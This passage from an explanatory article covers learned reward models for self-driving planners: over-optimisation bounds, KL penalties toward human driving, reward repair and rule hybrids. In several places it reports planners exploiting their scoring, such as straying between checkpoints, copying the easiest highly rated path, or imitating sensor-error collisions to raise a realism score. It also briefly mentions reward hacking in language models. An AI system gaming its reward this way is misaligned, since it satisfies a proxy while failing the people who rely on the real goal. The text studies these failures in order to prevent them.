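Bakshi and Bose explain this with a bound. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to the best k of N plans. Compared with the average plan,

> true gain ≥ predicted gain − error spread × √(N ÷ k − 1)

The error spread is the standard deviation of the reward model's mistakes across the plans. Suppose there are 256 plans, their predicted scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread is 0.5. Averaging over the best 64 plans gives a predicted gain of about 1.27 and a guaranteed gain of about 0.4. Picking only the best plan raises the predicted gain to about 2.8 but lowers the guaranteed gain to about −5.2. The guaranteed gain is the worst case, so a hard search may still turn out well.

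A reward model can agree with nearly all of a person's judgements and still lead to failure. The mistakes that matter are the ones it makes on the plans the planner proposes, and accuracy on ordinary test pairs can't reveal them.

More labels sometimes help. With 2,000 simulated labels, hard search became safe in the drawer task, but it still failed badly in a task where the arm had to slide a plate.

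No published driving experiment appears to have measured this directly. Such an experiment would train on a learned reward with increasing optimisation pressure and track a separate measure of good driving. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closest by training planners on a score built from human ratings. Waymo's raters had rated up to three paths for each scene, and a fixed formula calculates the score by comparing the planner's path with those paths.

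Before training, Lu and colleagues identified two ways to exploit the formula. It checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so the path can stray between those times. It also counts only the best match, so a planner can specialise in whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. The researchers added checks at one, two and four seconds and combined the matches, giving more weight to paths raters liked.

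Their best planner improved from 7.70 to 8.21 on scenes kept out of training. The improvement on the training scenes was roughly three times as large, judging by the combined average. Several simpler versions of the method peaked on the held-out scenes and then got worse as training continued.

This may be overfitting, though it looks like Goodhart's law. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the same task, from over-optimisation, where it gets better at the proxy and worse at the true goal. Lu and colleagues used almost the same score for training and testing, so the decline suggests overfitting. Their results can't show whether people would have liked the later driving less.

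A learned reward is also harder to inspect. Anyone can read the crash penalty in the running example and see that it is too small. If the reward is a neural network, a designer can still compare its scores for a parked car and a car that crashes halfway, as Knox and colleagues did for written rewards. But even if the network passes that test, the designer knows little about how it will score other situations, because there is no formula to read.

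### Staying close to human driving

One way to limit the damage is to penalise an agent for driving unlike people. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, combined self-play with a reference network that had learned to predict human driving. The agents earned reward for reaching their goals and lost it for collisions and leaving the road. The training also included this penalty, known as KL divergence:

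> penalty = sum over actions of (agent's probability × ln(agent's probability ÷ human probability))

In the van example, human drivers wait 40% of the time, pull out 59% of the time and squeeze past 1% of the time. An agent that does these in the same proportions gets no penalty. One that always pulls out gets a penalty of 0.53, and one that always squeezes past gets a penalty of 4.6.

Chang and colleagues also tried a reward for choosing actions that the reference network considered likely. An agent can maximise that reward by always taking the most common human action, so behind the van it would always pull out. In their tests, this reward made driving less varied, and without the KL penalty it did not improve overall realism. Realism, measured by similarity to recorded driving, was 0.70 with the ordinary task reward, 0.69 with rewards for goals and likely actions, and 0.73 with the goal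 reward and the KL penalty.

The realism score has its own flaws. In one scene, the agent lost points for continuing safely along the road because the recorded driver had turned into a car park. When sensor errors made a recorded car appear to hit something, an agent could score higher by copying the apparent collision.

In their 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues needed much less human data. They trained a small imitation network on 30 minutes of driving, made up of about 200 nine-second clips, then used it to guide 20 billion steps of self-play. The reward was just 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They tested the agents among recorded human drivers:

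| Result | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal without a collision or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Realism | 0.680 | 0.725 |

The human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the agents left the road more often, so the overall success rate hardly changed. The remaining collisions were usually less severe, with 2.0% of at-fault collisions changing a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3% without human data. Agents trained with human data took 6.4 seconds on average to reach their goals, compared with 3.8 seconds for those trained without it. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that people want to arrive on time, not as early as possible, whereas discounting encourages an agent to hurry.

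The imitation network succeeded in only 37% of scenes by itself, so the agents did more than copy it. The human data mainly helped them choose among the many safe ways to reach a goal. But the agents received no information about traffic lights, so the study can't show whether this method would teach them to stop at red. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate was still between 2.1% and 2.8%, partly because the recorded cars couldn't react.

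Penalizing an agent for departing from human driving also preserves human faults. If most drivers roll through a certain stop sign, the penalty will discourage the agent from stopping fully. A stronger penalty protects better against strange behaviour but makes it harder for the agent to improve on human driving.

### Updating the reward and adding rules

Another response is to collect new judgements as the agent changes. Reward repair does this in every round. Bakshi and Bose also found that labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more than any other fix they tried, presumably because these labels correct the reward where the planner exploits it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining with new human feedback slows over-optimisation in language models, but that each round helps less than the last.

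New judgements can also show how far to trust a reward. Bakshi and Bose used 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own plans to estimate the spread of the reward model's errors, and limited the search to match. This was their safest fix, but in the drawer and plate tasks the robot got only 86–94% of the return it got by imitation without search. The method also can't detect a mistake that the reward model shares with the person ranking the plans. If both fail to account for a cyclist hidden behind a van, more comparisons by the same person won't reveal the mistake.

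Developers can also combine learned judgement with rules. For their highest-scoring planner, Chen and colleagues combined rule-based scores with preferences and considered only the quarter of candidate paths closest to the human driver's (*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). This keeps very unusual paths out of the preferences, but it also excludes good driving that looks unlike the human driver's recorded path.

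A sensible division would use rules for what a simulator can measure reliably, such as collisions, and learned judgement for what is hard to define, such as whether a merge was considerate. DriveReward partly reverses this by using a learned score for red lights, because the original PDM score doesn't check them. Its legality score agreed with the test labels 97.6% of the time, but those labels came from the larger vision-language model. If that model misses a red light, DriveReward can learn to miss it too, and the test will count its answer as correct.
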